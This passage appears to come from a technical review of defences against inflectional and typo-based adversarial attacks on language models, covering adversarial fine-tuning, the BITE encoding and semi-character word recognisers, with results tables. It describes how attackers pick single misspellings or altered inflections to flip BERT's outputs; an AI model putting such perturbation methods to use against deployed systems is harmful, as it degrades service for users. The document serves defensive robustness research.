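| M2M100 | 76.48 | 75.79 | 3.94 | 0.22 |
| mBART | 78.38 | 78.27 | 3.61 | 0.19 |

The fourth model, NLLB, behaved the same way. Extra training on clean text left the models almost as fragile as before, so the robustness comes from training on the errors. Scores on clean text fell by at most 0.7 points. Results were similar for four other language pairs, including French to Spanish, for which Issam and colleagues used a French version of the search. These results don't prove that their models are more robust than the one in *It's Morphin' Time!*, because they tested on the same kind of error as they trained on, report no fresh attack, and used COMET scores, which are not comparable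 with BLEU. But the results do suggest that a loss of 3 BLEU is avoidable.

The two experiments also point in different directions on how much data the method needs. Tan and colleagues tried to save computation by fine-tuning on random subsets of the translation data:

| Share of original data | Clean text (BLEU) | Old adversaries (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| One twentieth | 30.90 | 24.95 |
| One quarter | 36.59 | 29.46 |
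| All | 40.60 | 31.99 |

In the 2020 experiment, the model lost 12 points on clean text when fine-tuned on a twentieth of the data, and the researchers concluded that the method needs the entire original set. Issam and colleagues had only about 22,000 sentences per language pair for fine-tuning models that translate from English, and fewer than 6,000 for those that translate from French. They updated only the *encoder*, the half of a translation model that reads the source sentence, and kept the version that did best on separate development data. Either precaution could have protected the models' existing abilities. If so, the earlier poor results with subsets come from the fine-tuning setup, and developers may need much less data than the 2020 experiment suggests.

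### One dataset at a time

Tan and colleagues see a more basic weakness in adversarial fine-tuning. They compare it to "curing the symptom rather than addressing the root cause", because developers would have to repeat it for every dataset from a new domain. A model that has learned to handle altered inflections in questions about Wikipedia may not handle them in legal letters.

Tan and colleagues found evidence of this in *Mind Your Inflections!*, which compares adversarial fine-tuning with an encoding. They fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Under attack, the fine-tuned model was right 83.87% of the time on the kinds of text it had trained on, but only 75.77% on other kinds. The first figure is odd because it is slightly higher than the 83.86% on clean text, and a successful attack should lower accuracy.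 The second is still 16 points better than the result without adversarial fine-tuning, so much of the protection carried over.

One way to avoid the repetition is to learn the variation once and reuse it. Held, Ziems and Yang (2023) did this for dialects in *TADA*, using an *adapter*, a small set of extra layers added to a model whose own parameters stay fixed. They used a rule-based program to rewrite 1,000 Standard English sentences with the grammar of a dialect such as African American English. Then they trained the adapter to bring the model's internal representation of each dialect sentence close to that of the Standard English original. Training took about half an hour on a single consumer graphics card. Developers can combine the adapter with any task component trained on Standard English.

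On seven language-understanding tasks in African American English, the adapter raised the average score from 74.7 to 77.5. Adding dialect examples to the training data of each task separately raised it to 80.8, so the reusable adapter achieved a little under half of that gain. The average overstates the adapter's gain on most tasks, because about 2.2 of the 2.8 points came from one task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, where the score rose from 14.1 to 29.5. The gain for Singaporean English was 3.9 points, again mostly from that task, and for Indian and Nigerian English it was less than half a point. The same rule-based program generated the test sentences, and nobody searched for harmful ones.

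Developers can also adapt the sampling method to a dialect by replacing the adversarial weights with the frequencies of word forms in a particular community's English, as Salesforce points out in a blog post about the work, *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations*. This would answer the complaint that MORPHEUS does not imitate real speakers, and the weights would no longer come from the test data. But developers would still have to fine-tune every model for every task, and someone would have to collect enough of the dialect to count its word forms. Other languages are less of an obstacle, since Jayanthi and Pratapa (2021), in *A Study of Morphological Robustness of Neural Machine Translation*, rebuilt the search around dictionaries of word forms in many languages.

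### Why not correct the grammar first?

The anonymous reviewers of *It's Morphin' Time!* suggested putting a grammar corrector in front of the model instead. Tan and colleagues agreed that this would probably help, but objected that the corrector is often another Transformer. Somebody would have to maintain a second model and its training data, and the combined system would use twice the resources for each text. They feared that institutions with little money would give minority users a worse service rather than pay for the corrector. Adversarial fine-tuning does not increase the resources needed to run the model.

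They did not test a corrector, so their argument is only about resources, and the claim of doubling assumes the corrector is about as large as the task model. A corrector much smaller than the task model would add only a small percentage. One corrector can also serve many tasks and domains, so which option uses fewer resources depends on how many models a developer has to protect and how much text they process. A developer with one busy translation system should prefer fine-tuning, while one with dozens of little-used classifiers might be better off with a corrector.

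Fine-tuning may build something like a corrector inside the model. Issam and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect ungrammatical words from the encoder's internal vectors. In the models fine-tuned on errors, the classifiers' accuracy rose over roughly the first half of the encoder's layers and then fell. Over the same layers, the wrong word's vector moved towards the correct word's, and in most cases ended up very close to it. The vectors also moved closer in the original models, partly because the two words share a context, but they remained further apart. Issam and colleagues conclude that the encoder first detects the error and then corrects it. They also found that fine-tuning the encoder alone gave almost as much robustness as fine-tuning the whole model, while fine-tuning only the decoder, which writes the translation, did not.

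## Encoding the base form and the inflection separately

Adversarial fine-tuning trains a model on many altered sentences, from which it must learn that "return" and "returned" are forms of one verb. *Mind Your Inflections!*, by Tan and colleagues, proposes Base-Inflection Encoding (BITE), which instead puts that information into the input by writing each inflected word as its base form and a grammatical symbol.

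Translation researchers had been encoding grammatical features separately since at least 2006, mostly to cope with languages that have many more word forms than English. Tan and colleagues used the same idea as a defence.

### From a sentence to symbols

BITE encodes a text in five steps:

1. A program splits the text into words and punctuation marks.
2. A part-of-speech tagger labels each word with a tag from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text annotated by linguists. These tags record the inflection as well as the part of speech. VBD, for example, stands for a verb in the past tense and NNS for a plural noun.
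3. For each noun, verb and adjective, another program looks up the base form in a dictionary, or works it out by rule if the dictionary lacks the word.
4. If the word is inflected, BITE writes the base form followed by the tag as a special symbol. All other words stay as they are.
5. The model's usual subword tokeniser processes the result, so it can still split a rare base form into fragments.

"Took", "taking" and "taken" all become "take" plus a symbol for the inflection. A tokeniser that only cuts words into pieces can't do this, because "took" does not contain "take".

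The table shows the question about the suspended team before and after the MORPHEUS attack, assuming that the tagger reads "suspended" as a participle and "returned" as a past tense:

| Question | Encoded with BITE |
|---|---|
| When is the suspended team scheduled to return? | When be `VBZ` the suspend `VBN` team schedule `VBN` to return ? |
| When are the suspended team schedule to returned? | When be `VBP` the suspend `VBN` team schedule to return `VBD` ? |

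The attack changed three words, and the two encoded lines also differ in three places, but only in their grammatical symbols. The verbs "be", "schedule" and "return" are the same in both.

Tan and colleagues found that BITE made the encoded versions of clean and attacked sentences only 1 to 2.5% more similar. They attribute the method's robustness directly to this increase, but it looks too small to explain the results below. A more likely reason is that each difference does less harm, because a model can learn to give little weight to a tense symbol but not to the word "return".

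The encoding erases some differences in inflection. The Penn Treebank has one past-tense tag for both "was" and "were", so "we was moving", from an interview with an African American speaker, gets the same code as "we were moving". The drawback is that the speaker's original wording can't be recovered from the code. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the original sentence is not always recoverable, for example when a verb has two past tenses, such as "dived" and "dove". This matters little for a classifier, but it matters for a model that has to write text in the same code.

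### Attacking BERT with and without the encoding

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a 110-million-parameter version of BERT twice, once on ordinary text and once on text encoded with BITE. BITE's grammatical symbols were new to BERT, so they were assigned to unused places in its vocabulary and learned during fine-tuning. The researchers then ran MORPHEUS separately against each model. The attack on the BITE model therefore covered the whole system, including the tagger, and could exploit the tagger's mistakes.

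The tasks were question answering on SQuAD 2.0, scored by F1, and classifying sentence pairs from MultiNLI, scored by accuracy. MultiNLI has a *matched* test set, drawn from the same kinds of text as the training set, and a *mismatched* one, drawn from other kinds.

| Test | Clean, ordinary | Clean, BITE | Attack, ordinary | Attack, BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, matched | 83.44 | 83.01 | 58.70 | 76.11 |
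| MultiNLI, mismatched | 83.59 | 83.50 | 59.75 | 76.64 |
| SQuAD 2.0, all questions | 72.75 | 72.71 | 59.32 | 69.23 |
| SQuAD 2.0, answerable questions | 74.58 | 74.50 | 61.37 | 71.33 |

On the matched sentences, the attack lowered the ordinary model's score by almost 25 points and the BITE model's by 7. On clean text, BITE lowered the score by less than half a point in every test.

Little of this gain can come from repairing split words such as "danc" and "ing". According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), BERT and DeBERTa split only 2% to 7% of English words. Most inflected forms already had their own token in BERT, so the benefit probably comes from giving those forms a shared token. Repairing splits might matter more for models that generate text, such as GPT-2 and Llama, which split 35% to 42% of words.

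### Against adversarial fine-tuning

Tan and colleagues then compared BITE with their own earlier defence. They trained the ordinary BERT model for an extra epoch on the enlarged training set and, to keep the comparison fair, trained the BITE model for an extra epoch on the original clean set.

| Test | Clean, adversarial fine-tuning | Clean, BITE | Attack, adversarial fine-tuning | Attack, BITE |
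|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, matched | 83.86 | 82.21 | 83.87 | 81.05 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 83.86 | 83.36 | 75.77 | 81.04 |
| SQuAD 2.0, all questions | 74.45 | 73.69 | 68.23 | 70.66 |
| SQuAD 2.0, answerable questions | 79.07 | 75.46 | 72.21 | 72.56 |

Under attack, BITE scores higher than adversarial fine-tuning in three of the four tests, although its lead on answerable questions is too small to mean much. On clean text, adversarial fine-tuning scores higher in every test, by up to 3.6 points.

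Part of the clean-text advantage may come from more training. With four altered copies beside every original, one epoch of adversarial fine-tuning contains about five times as many updates as one epoch on the clean set. Tan and colleagues offer this explanation, and the results on answerable questions support it, since one extra clean epoch raised the BITE model's score from 74.50 to 75.46. On matched MultiNLI, however, the same extra epoch lowered its clean accuracy from 83.01 to 82.21, so more training would not necessarily close the gap there. Training a BITE model for the same number of updates would have shown whether extra training explains the advantage.

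The extra epoch had a much larger effect under attack. On the matched sentences, the BITE model's accuracy rose from 76.11 to 81.05, although its training included no altered sentences. Perhaps BERT needed longer to learn what the new symbols meant, or how safely it could ignore them. The ordinary model did not get an extra clean epoch, so further training may help by itself. The translation experiments by Issam and colleagues make this less likely, because further training on clean text left their models almost as fragile as before.

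Adversarial fine-tuning beats BITE under attack in only one test, matched MultiNLI. Its score there, 83.87, is odd because it is slightly higher than the score on clean text. The clean scores on the matched and mismatched sets are also identical to two decimal places, even though the sets contain different sentences. Somebody may have copied a number into the wrong cell.

A mistake in the matched score would affect more than the number of tests BITE won. The drop from 83.87 to 75.77 is the evidence that adversarial fine-tuning works less well on unfamiliar kinds of text, while BITE scored almost the same on both. If the true matched score were closer to 76, adversarial fine-tuning would have transferred well, and BITE would have beaten it in all four tests.

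BITE needs no altered copies, but it lengthens every text. In Tan and colleagues' sample of Wikipedia and books, about 18% of the words were inflected and so needed an extra symbol. When they trained new subword tokenisers on encoded text, the average sequence grew by less than 13% in most cases, because the tokenisers made better use of their vocabularies. They did not combine BITE with adversarial fine-tuning, though a developer could.

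### Translation, trained from the start

BERT's tokeniser and original training predated BITE, but for English-to-German translation Tan and colleagues could use the encoding from the start. They trained a large Transformer on 4.3 million sentence pairs, applied BITE only to the English side, and built the tokeniser's vocabulary from the encoded text.

The BITE model reached its best point after 20,000 updates, compared with 28,000 for the ordinary model. At the reported training speed, this saves more than four hours on eight graphics processors. The BITE model also translated clean text slightly better, with a BLEU score of 29.61 against 29.13. Under attack, it scored 17.77, compared with 14.71 for the ordinary model.

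That is much weaker protection than BERT received. The attack still removed 40% of the BITE model's score, compared with about half of the ordinary model's. The English-French model in *It's Morphin' Time!* lost only about a fifth of its score to a fresh attack after adversarial fine-tuning. The language pairs differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but BITE plausibly does worse here because a translation model has to carry tense and number over into the other language and so can't learn to ignore the grammatical symbols. If the attack changes "struck" to "strikes", a faithful translation will be in the present tense, and its BLEU score will be lower because the reference translation is in the past tense.

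The small gain on clean text may come from the tokeniser. With a vocabulary of 20,000 entries, a common subword method trained on ordinary text split "tumbled" into "t" and "umbled". After training on BITE's output, it represented the base form, "tumble", as a single token. One entry can serve all forms of a verb, which leaves room for other words. For vocabularies below 10,000 entries, Tan and colleagues found that the most frequent base forms and inflection symbols covered 5% to 7% more of the running text than the most frequent ordinary words.

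In the notes to their code, Tan, Joty and colleagues advise developers who train their own tokeniser to replace tags such as VBD with single characters. Otherwise the tokeniser counts the letters of the tags as part of the text and wastes vocabulary entries on them.

### Leaving the grammar out

If an attacker can still change only the grammatical symbols, a developer might do better to drop the information they carry. Tan and colleagues tested this by replacing every grammatical symbol with the same meaningless one, so the model's input showed that a word was inflected but not how.

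| Test | Clean, BITE | Clean, shared symbol | Attack, BITE | Attack, shared symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, matched | 83.01 | 82.28 | 76.11 | 80.17 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 83.50 | 83.18 | 76.64 | 81.21 |
| SQuAD 2.0, all questions | 72.71 | 72.90 | 69.23 | 69.29 |
| SQuAD 2.0, answerable questions | 74.50 | 68.85 | 71.33 | 70.68 |
| English to German (BLEU) | 29.61 | 28.14 | 17.77 | 20.91 |

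On MultiNLI, encoding the base form and the inflection separately raised accuracy under attack by 4 to 5 points and lowered it on clean text by less than a point. Whether one sentence follows from another rarely depends on verb tense. The translation model gained about 3 BLEU under attack but lost 1.5 on clean text, which is a large loss if most users write Standard English. Question answering showed no clear gain in robustness.

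The loss of more than 5 points on clean answerable questions is weaker evidence that grammar matters for finding answers than it looks, because the figure may be wrong. As with the matched MultiNLI score, the model appears to do better under attack (70.68) than on clean text (68.85). If the clean figure is right, the model must have improved on unanswerable questions by about as much as it got worse on answerable ones, since the score on all questions hardly changed. That would happen if it replied "no answer" more often.

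Even with a shared symbol, the attack still had some effect. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the tagger, which can mislabel words in the altered sentences. The encoding also gives base forms no symbol, so changing "scheduled" to "schedule" still removes a symbol and changing "return" to "returned" still adds one. A developer could prevent this by reducing words to their base forms and adding no symbols, but that would remove even more information.

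### Perplexity on two dialects

Tan and colleagues also tested BITE on real dialect text, because people who speak non-standard English don't choose their word forms to make a model fail. There was little labelled data for tasks in such dialects, so they measured how well BERT predicted hidden words, assuming that a model that predicts a dialect well will also do well on tasks in it.

They used two collections. One held just under 50,000 lines from interviews with African Americans born between 1891 and 2005, and the other 2.2 million lines from a Singaporean technology forum. They trained BERT further on Wikipedia and books, with and without BITE, and showed neither model any dialect text. The measure is *pseudo-perplexity*:

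$$\text{pPPL}=\exp\left(\frac{S}{0.15\,N}\right)$$

Here $S$ is the sum of the model's negative log-probabilities for the hidden items, 0.15 is the share of items hidden, and $N$ is the number of items in the text. A lower value means better predictions.

By this measure, BITE helped a great deal with both dialects. But BITE also increases $N$, because every grammatical symbol counts as an item, and a larger $N$ lowers the result even if the model predicts no better. The last column below gives BITE's score recalculated with the original number of words:

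| Text | Ordinary | BITE, as published | BITE, original word count |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American Vernacular English | 13.92 | 9.84 | 13.99 |
| Colloquial Singapore English | 92.58 | 52.67 | about 90 |
| Standard English | 7.72 | 7.92 | 10.84 |

(The published totals for Singapore English reproduce the published perplexities only if two of them have changed places, and the table assumes that they have.)

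With the original word count, the improvement on African American English disappears and the one on Singapore English shrinks to about 3%. On Standard English, BITE looks clearly worse. Tan and colleagues discuss their choice of $N$ in their appendix, after a reviewer objected to an earlier version of the measure. They argue that using the same $N$ would penalise BITE unfairly, since it has to predict more items.

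This is partly right, because the test hides items separately and a model can often predict a symbol from the base form beside it. Adding the surprisal of "walk" to that of its tense symbol therefore doesn't exactly give the surprisal of "walked". But the published method errs in the other direction, because easily predicted symbols lower the average. Tan and colleagues noticed this with the meaningless shared symbol, which gave the lowest perplexity of all, and attributed the result to the symbol's predictability.

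They also ran a version that avoids the problem by reducing words to their base forms without adding symbols, so $N$ stays the same. Perplexity fell from 13.92 to 13.27 on African American English and from 92.58 to 85.43 on Singapore English, but rose from 7.72 to 7.87 on Standard English. So shared base forms probably help with dialects, but by 5% to 8% rather than the 29% to 43% that the published BITE figures imply.

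Dialects also differ from Standard English in ways other than inflection. The interviews include the phrase "father mother house", which lacks possessive endings that BITE cannot restore. Singapore English has particles such as "lah" and "lor" that are rare in BERT's training data. *Multi-VALUE* (2022) covers much more of this variation. Its rules for 189 linguistic structures can turn ordinary training data into synthetic dialect data. Training on such data improved robustness to dialects, but it enlarges the training set, which BITE was meant to avoid.

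### When the tagger is wrong

BITE depends on a part-of-speech tagger trained on annotated text. The one Tan and colleagues used labels 97.2% of words correctly in *Wall Street Journal* articles, which are edited Standard English, but it does worse on the kind of sentence BITE is supposed to help with. In "it could turns out even better", it labelled "turns" as a singular noun, so BITE treated the word as a base form and did not split it. Taggers use the surrounding words to choose a label, and the "-s" ending was unexpected after "could".

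Misspellings make tagging harder still. Muñoz-Ortiz and Vilares (2023), in *Another Dead End for Morphological Tags?*, measured this by adding typos to text in 14 languages, including English. Their taggers assigned the correct detailed tag to 87.80% of words in clean text, 84.59% when a fifth of the content words had one typo each, and 70.85% when all of them did.

They also tested how wrong tags affect *parsers*, programs that work out which word in a sentence depends on which. They gave three parsers the tags as extra information. With every content word misspelled, the most accurate parser scored 70.59 without tags, 61.14 with tags predicted from the misspelled text, and 74.35 with tags predicted from the clean text. Tags would therefore protect against typos if the tagger were robust, but an ordinary tagger makes the parser less accurate. Another parser showed the same pattern, while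 the weakest one gained a little even from unreliable tags.

These parsers also received the original word, so they could compensate for a wrong tag. BITE replaces the word according to its tag, so a tagging error has more effect. However, the parsers and taggers were small models without BERT's training on large amounts of text, so a modern tagger might make fewer errors. Tan and colleagues suggest using a tagger built to tolerate misspellings, or training one on text in the relevant dialect.

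A tagger for another language needs annotated text in that language, and for many languages there is hardly any. Languages with more inflection than English would also need more symbols per sentence, and Tan and colleagues warn that the sequences could become extremely long.

### What became of the idea

BITE has not seen much further development. As of April 2024, the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms dated the last change to BITE's code to March 2023. Nobody seems to have retested the encoding against an attack. The problem it addresses remains, since the 14 models tested by Altıntaş and colleagues still lost accuracy on average when English inflections changed.

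Other researchers have split words in similar ways, usually for languages with complicated word forms. *Modeling Target-Side Morphology in Neural Machine Translation* (2022) replaces German words in the output of a translation system with a base form and a tag before subword splitting. German verbs often change their vowel, as "schweigen" (to be silent) does in the past tense, and ordinary splitting can't relate the two stems. In Amharic, two forms of a word can share a root even when no string of characters spells that root in both. *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?* (2026) describes an encoding for Amharic that stores the root and the surrounding pattern separately and can restore the word exactly.

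A tokeniser may not be able to restore the original text exactly. *Morpheus* (2026) presents a Turkish tokeniser, unrelated to the attack of the same name, and compares it with an older one that reduces word parts to a standard form. The older tokeniser matches the grammatical structure of words slightly better, but in 1.9% of cases the combined length of its pieces differs from the length of the original.

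It's also unclear how much grammatical splitting helps on ordinary tasks. *LAMB* (2026) cites gains on several Latin tasks, while *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology* (2025) found that in Telugu a plain tokeniser did best overall, ahead of most variants that used a grammatical analyser.

The closest relative of BITE among recent methods comes from Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2025), in *Vocab Diet*. They also represent "walked" as "walk" plus past tense, but they add the two as vectors instead of writing them one after the other:

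$$e_{\text{walked}}=e_{\text{walk}}+e_{\text{past}}$$

The vector for the past tense is the average difference between the vectors of past-tense verbs and those of their base forms, taken from an existing model. Adding it to the base form's vector gives a single vector, so the sequence gets no longer. A dictionary of word forms replaces the tagger, so an odd sentence can't cause tagging errors. But the dictionary ignores context and treats "walks" the same way whether it is a noun or a verb. A misspelled word is usually missing from the dictionary, so it goes through the ordinary tokeniser.

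Reif and colleagues first tested whether Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, could interpret such sums, using a prompt to find out which word it took each one for. When the inflected word had its own token in the original vocabulary, the model recognised 92% of plurals and 71% of past tenses directly from the sum. For words without their own token, the figures were 30% and 9%, or 56% and 29% if recognition in any of the first ten layers counted. The researchers therefore left out the combinations that the model failed to recognise.

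They then removed about 10,000 inflected and capitalised forms from the model's vocabulary and trained only the added vectors. The average score on nine English tasks fell from 62.9 to 62.1. Scores on individual tasks changed much more, from a loss of 8.3 points on a trivia test to a gain of 6.9 on a test of common sense. Generating text became 0.8% slower. In the version Reif and colleagues published in July 2026, the method frees 10% to 40% of the vocabulary and also works when developers use it from the start of training.

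The method is meant to make room in the vocabulary for other words and languages, and it was tested on ordinary text. In principle it should offer some of BITE's protection, since changing a word's ending would shift its vector by a fixed amount and leave the base form's part unchanged. But BERT had to be fine-tuned before it could handle BITE's symbols under attack, and an existing model given these summed vectors might respond to a wrong tense just as it does now.

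Existing models also differ in how regularly they represent inflection. Reif and colleagues found that models with 8,000 to 10,000 English words in their vocabulary, such as Llama 2, tend to represent a given ending as much the same shift across different words. Models with around 40,000, such as the larger Gemma 2, are more likely to store each form as a separate word. Developers have been making vocabularies larger, which reduces computation on ordinary text but leaves less of the shared structure that BITE was designed to supply.

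## A word recogniser in front of the classifier

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) put a small neural network, a *word recogniser*, in front of the classifier to correct misspellings such as "beuatiful". The recogniser reads the text, typos included, and outputs a correctly spelled word for each position. The classifier receives only this output, so for a sentence $s$ the system computes $C(W(s))$, where $W$ is the recogniser and $C$ the classifier. Developers train the two parts separately.

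One of their examples is a film review that reads "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness". Changing "beautiful" to "beuatiful", or "downbeat" to "dwnbeat", makes a classifier label the review negative. With the recogniser in front, the classifier labels both altered versions positive again.

### Encoding a misspelled word by hand

The recogniser's design comes from Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues (2016), in *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network*. They started from research on reading, which shows that people can read "Cmabrigde Uinervtisy" with little trouble. In one eye-tracking experiment, jumbled letters slowed readers down more at the beginning of a word than in the middle. The *semi-character* network therefore records a word's first letter, its last letter, and how often each letter occurs in between, without recording the order of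 the middle letters:

| Word | First | Middle letters | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| beautiful | b | a, e, f, i, t, u twice | l |
| beuatiful (swap) | b | a, e, f, i, t, u twice | l |
| beutiful (missing letter) | b | e, f, i, t, u twice | l |
| beauttiful (added letter) | b | a, e, f, i, t twice, u twice | l |
| beauriful (keyboard slip) | b | a, e, f, i, r, u twice | l |

The swap leaves the code unchanged, so the network receives the same input as for the correct word. The other typos change one or two of the counts. Pruthi and colleagues allowed for 66 characters, so each word becomes 3 × 66 = 198 numbers, nearly all of them zero.

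The network reads these codes in both directions along the sentence, so its output for each word also depends on the neighbouring words. It needs this context because some words have the same code, such as "form" and "from", or "there" and "three". *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) found that only 1,372 of about 1.09 million word forms in a large collection of British English share a code with another. BERT used the rest of the sentence to pick the right word 96.58% of the time. This figure is an average over sentences, so common words dominate it. The rest of each sentence was also spelled correctly. For "spectre", which has the same code as "sceptre", BERT was right only 39% of the time.

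In the notes to their code, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton show the recogniser turning "nicset atcing I have ever witsesed" into "nicest acting i have ever witnessed". "Nicset" and "atcing" have the same codes as the correct words. "Witsesed" also lacks an "n", which changes its code, so the network has to find a word with a similar code that fits the sentence.

Missing letters are the hardest to repair. In the tests by Sakaguchi and colleagues, the network restored 98.96% of scrambled words and 96.70% of words with an added letter, but only 85.74% of words with a letter missing. Without its "l", "place" becomes "pace", which is also a word, and "mss" could be "mess", "mass" or "miss". Enchant, a widely used spell-checker, did worse on all three kinds of error and restored 37% of the words with a missing letter.

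### Words outside the vocabulary

A recogniser of this kind can only output words from a fixed vocabulary. Pruthi and colleagues trained theirs on a set of 8,544 film reviews that contains over 16,000 different words, and capped the vocabulary at 10,000. For anything else, the network outputs a symbol that means "unknown". Sakaguchi and colleagues had tested only words within the vocabulary, but an attacker is free to misspell the others. Pruthi and colleagues compared three fallbacks for unknown words:

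- *Pass-through* hands the word on as typed, including any typo.
- The *neutral word* fallback replaces it with "a", which is about as common in positive reviews as in negative ones.
- The *background model* is a second recogniser, trained on 54,000 other film reviews, with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words. Its output replaces the unknown word.

Pruthi and colleagues first measured how many words each version got wrong when nearly every word of four or more letters contained a typo. Falling back on the background model worked best, with 6.9% of words wrong, compared with 10.2% for pass-through and 10.6% for the neutral word. After the Deadline, the best free spell-checker they found, got 11.2% wrong. About 5% of the words in the test reviews never appeared in the training reviews, and the system could restore these only with the background model's larger vocabulary. Using the background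 model for every word raised the error rate to 8.7%. They think this is because its vocabulary is so large and because word frequencies differ between the two collections.

### One typo in a film review

The main test was whether a classifier could still tell positive reviews from negative ones. The attacker could swap two neighbouring letters, drop a letter, add one, or replace one with its neighbour on the keyboard. The attacker could not change the first or last letter of a word, or alter very common words or words shorter than four letters.

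For a single edit, the search tried every allowed change until the classifier made a mistake, so the score is the true robust accuracy for this small set of edits, which few experiments on text can report. For two edits, the search kept the most damaging first edit before looking for a second, so a more thorough search might lower accuracy further. The edits rarely confused people. Of 50 checked reviews that had fooled a classifier, 48 still expressed the original opinion.

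These are the results for BERT, in per cent, when the attacker could use all four kinds of edit:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Data augmentation | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| After the Deadline | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Recogniser, pass-through | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Recogniser, background model | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
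| Recogniser, neutral word | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

A single well-chosen typo cut BERT's accuracy in half. Data augmentation made BERT slightly more vulnerable to attack than no defence. Adversarial training raised accuracy by about one point under a one-edit attack but lowered it by four under a two-edit attack. An ordinary spell-checker did much better than either. The recogniser with the neutral word raised accuracy under a one-edit attack to 75.0%, but lowered accuracy on clean text by two points.

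Typos hurt BERT more than they hurt a classifier that looks up whole words, even though BERT can still use the undamaged fragments of a misspelled word. With one edit, the whole-word classifier's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 58.6%, less than half of BERT's loss. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by the number of different inputs an attacker can produce. Adding one letter inside "beautiful" gives about 200 misspellings. A whole-word classifier treats nearly all of them as the same unknown word, but BERT's tokeniser can cut each one into a different sequence of fragments, any of which may mislead the model. This explanation also fits the finding that added letters hurt BERT more than swaps did (46.2% accuracy against 64.1%), since "beautiful" allows only six swaps.

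The semi-character code removes most of this choice. It doesn't depend on where a letter is added, so the 200 misspellings have only 26 different codes, one for each letter of the alphabet. All six swaps have the same code as the correct word. With the neutral word as fallback, BERT scored 88.3% both on clean text and after one or two swaps. With pass-through, one swap lowered its accuracy from 89.8% to 85.5%, because unknown words reached BERT with their letters still swapped.

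### Why training on typos did so little for BERT

For data augmentation, Pruthi and colleagues added one copy of each training review with a random edit and fine-tuned BERT on the enlarged set. For adversarial training, they repeatedly added edited reviews that the current model got wrong, until accuracy under attack on separate data stopped improving. Both models learned their training examples well but failed when the attacker misspelled words they had not seen in training.

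Pruthi and colleagues suggest that sentiment labels are too indirect a signal to learn spelling from. A "positive" or "negative" label carries at most one bit of information about a whole review. Picking the right word out of 10,000 carries up to 13 bits, and the recogniser trains on a correct answer for every word. If BERT misclassifies a review containing "beuatiful", the label shows that the answer was wrong but not that the word should have been "beautiful".

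This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The recogniser trained on far more misspellings, because its training text had a typo in almost every longer word while each augmented review had just one. Its code also cancels out swaps before any learning takes place. A fairer test would give BERT as many typos as the recogniser, or train a recogniser that reads letters in their actual order.

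Later results also show that adversarial training can work much better on BERT. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained BERT on film reviews against their own attack, Charmer, which can change any character, including first letters and spaces. At each training step, they looked for the most damaging single change to a sentence, and they also penalised the model for treating the clean and altered versions differently. The attack success rate for one change fell from 64.02% to 20.34%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.43% to 87.20%.

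That corresponds to a rise in accuracy under attack from about 33% to 69%. The recogniser's 75.0% is a little higher, but its attacker had fewer options. The weak result in 2019 therefore seems to come at least partly from how Pruthi and colleagues trained. However, the newer method loses more clean accuracy than the recogniser and needs a long search. To find one change, Charmer tests every position in the sentence, about 214 on average for these reviews, and then tries every character at the 20 most promising positions. The kind of perturbation used in training also matters. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT against replaced words instead, the success rate of letter changes rose slightly, to 67.34%.

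### Fewer outputs for an attacker to choose from

The background model restored the most words, but BERT was more robust with the neutral word, even though that left one and a half times as many errors. An error rate averages over typos, but an attacker needs only one typo that works. Suppose a rare word has 100 possible misspellings. One recogniser restores 95 of them and turns the rest into five different wrong words, while another turns all 100 into "a". The first makes far fewer errors, but it lets an attacker choose the most damaging of five wrong words, which might include "awful", whereas the second always produces "a".

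Pruthi and colleagues call the relevant property *sensitivity*. They define it as the expected share of perturbations that lead to distinct inputs for the classifier:

$$S=\mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\#_u\big(V(W(s'_1)),\dots,V(W(s'_n))\big)}{n}\right]$$

Here $s'_1,\dots,s'_n$ are the perturbed versions of a sentence $s$, and $W$ is the recogniser. The function $V$ turns the recognised text into the form the classifier reads, such as a list of word numbers, and $\#_u$ counts the distinct results. To measure sensitivity, they chose one word at random in each sentence and tried every edit of a given kind on it.

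Sensitivity values are comparable only within one kind of edit, because $n$ varies so much between kinds. All six swaps in "beautiful" have the same code, so they give one output and a sensitivity of one sixth, or 17%, the minimum for six edits. If all 200 added-letter misspellings gave one output, the sensitivity would be 0.5%. The measured averages for the neutral word were 17.5% for swaps and 0.8% for added letters, so in both cases most edits to a word gave the same output.

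Sensitivity also depends on the classifier, because a whole-word classifier treats all unknown words alike. This table combines all four kinds of edit and gives accuracy under a one-edit attack. All figures are percentages:

| Fallback | Words wrong | Sensitivity, BERT | Accuracy, BERT | Sensitivity, whole-word | Accuracy, whole-word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 10.2 | 30.3 | 68.0 | 11.3 | 63.2 |
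| Background model | 6.9 | 14.7 | 73.0 | 13.1 | 59.6 |
| Neutral word | 10.6 | 11.3 | 75.0 | 11.3 | 63.2 |

Both classifiers tend to be more accurate when the recogniser has lower sensitivity, while the share of words it gets wrong is a poor predictor of their accuracy. This is clearest for the whole-word classifier, which scored only one point higher with the most accurate recogniser than with no defence. Pass-through worked as well as the neutral word for this classifier, because the classifier could not tell one unknown misspelling from another.

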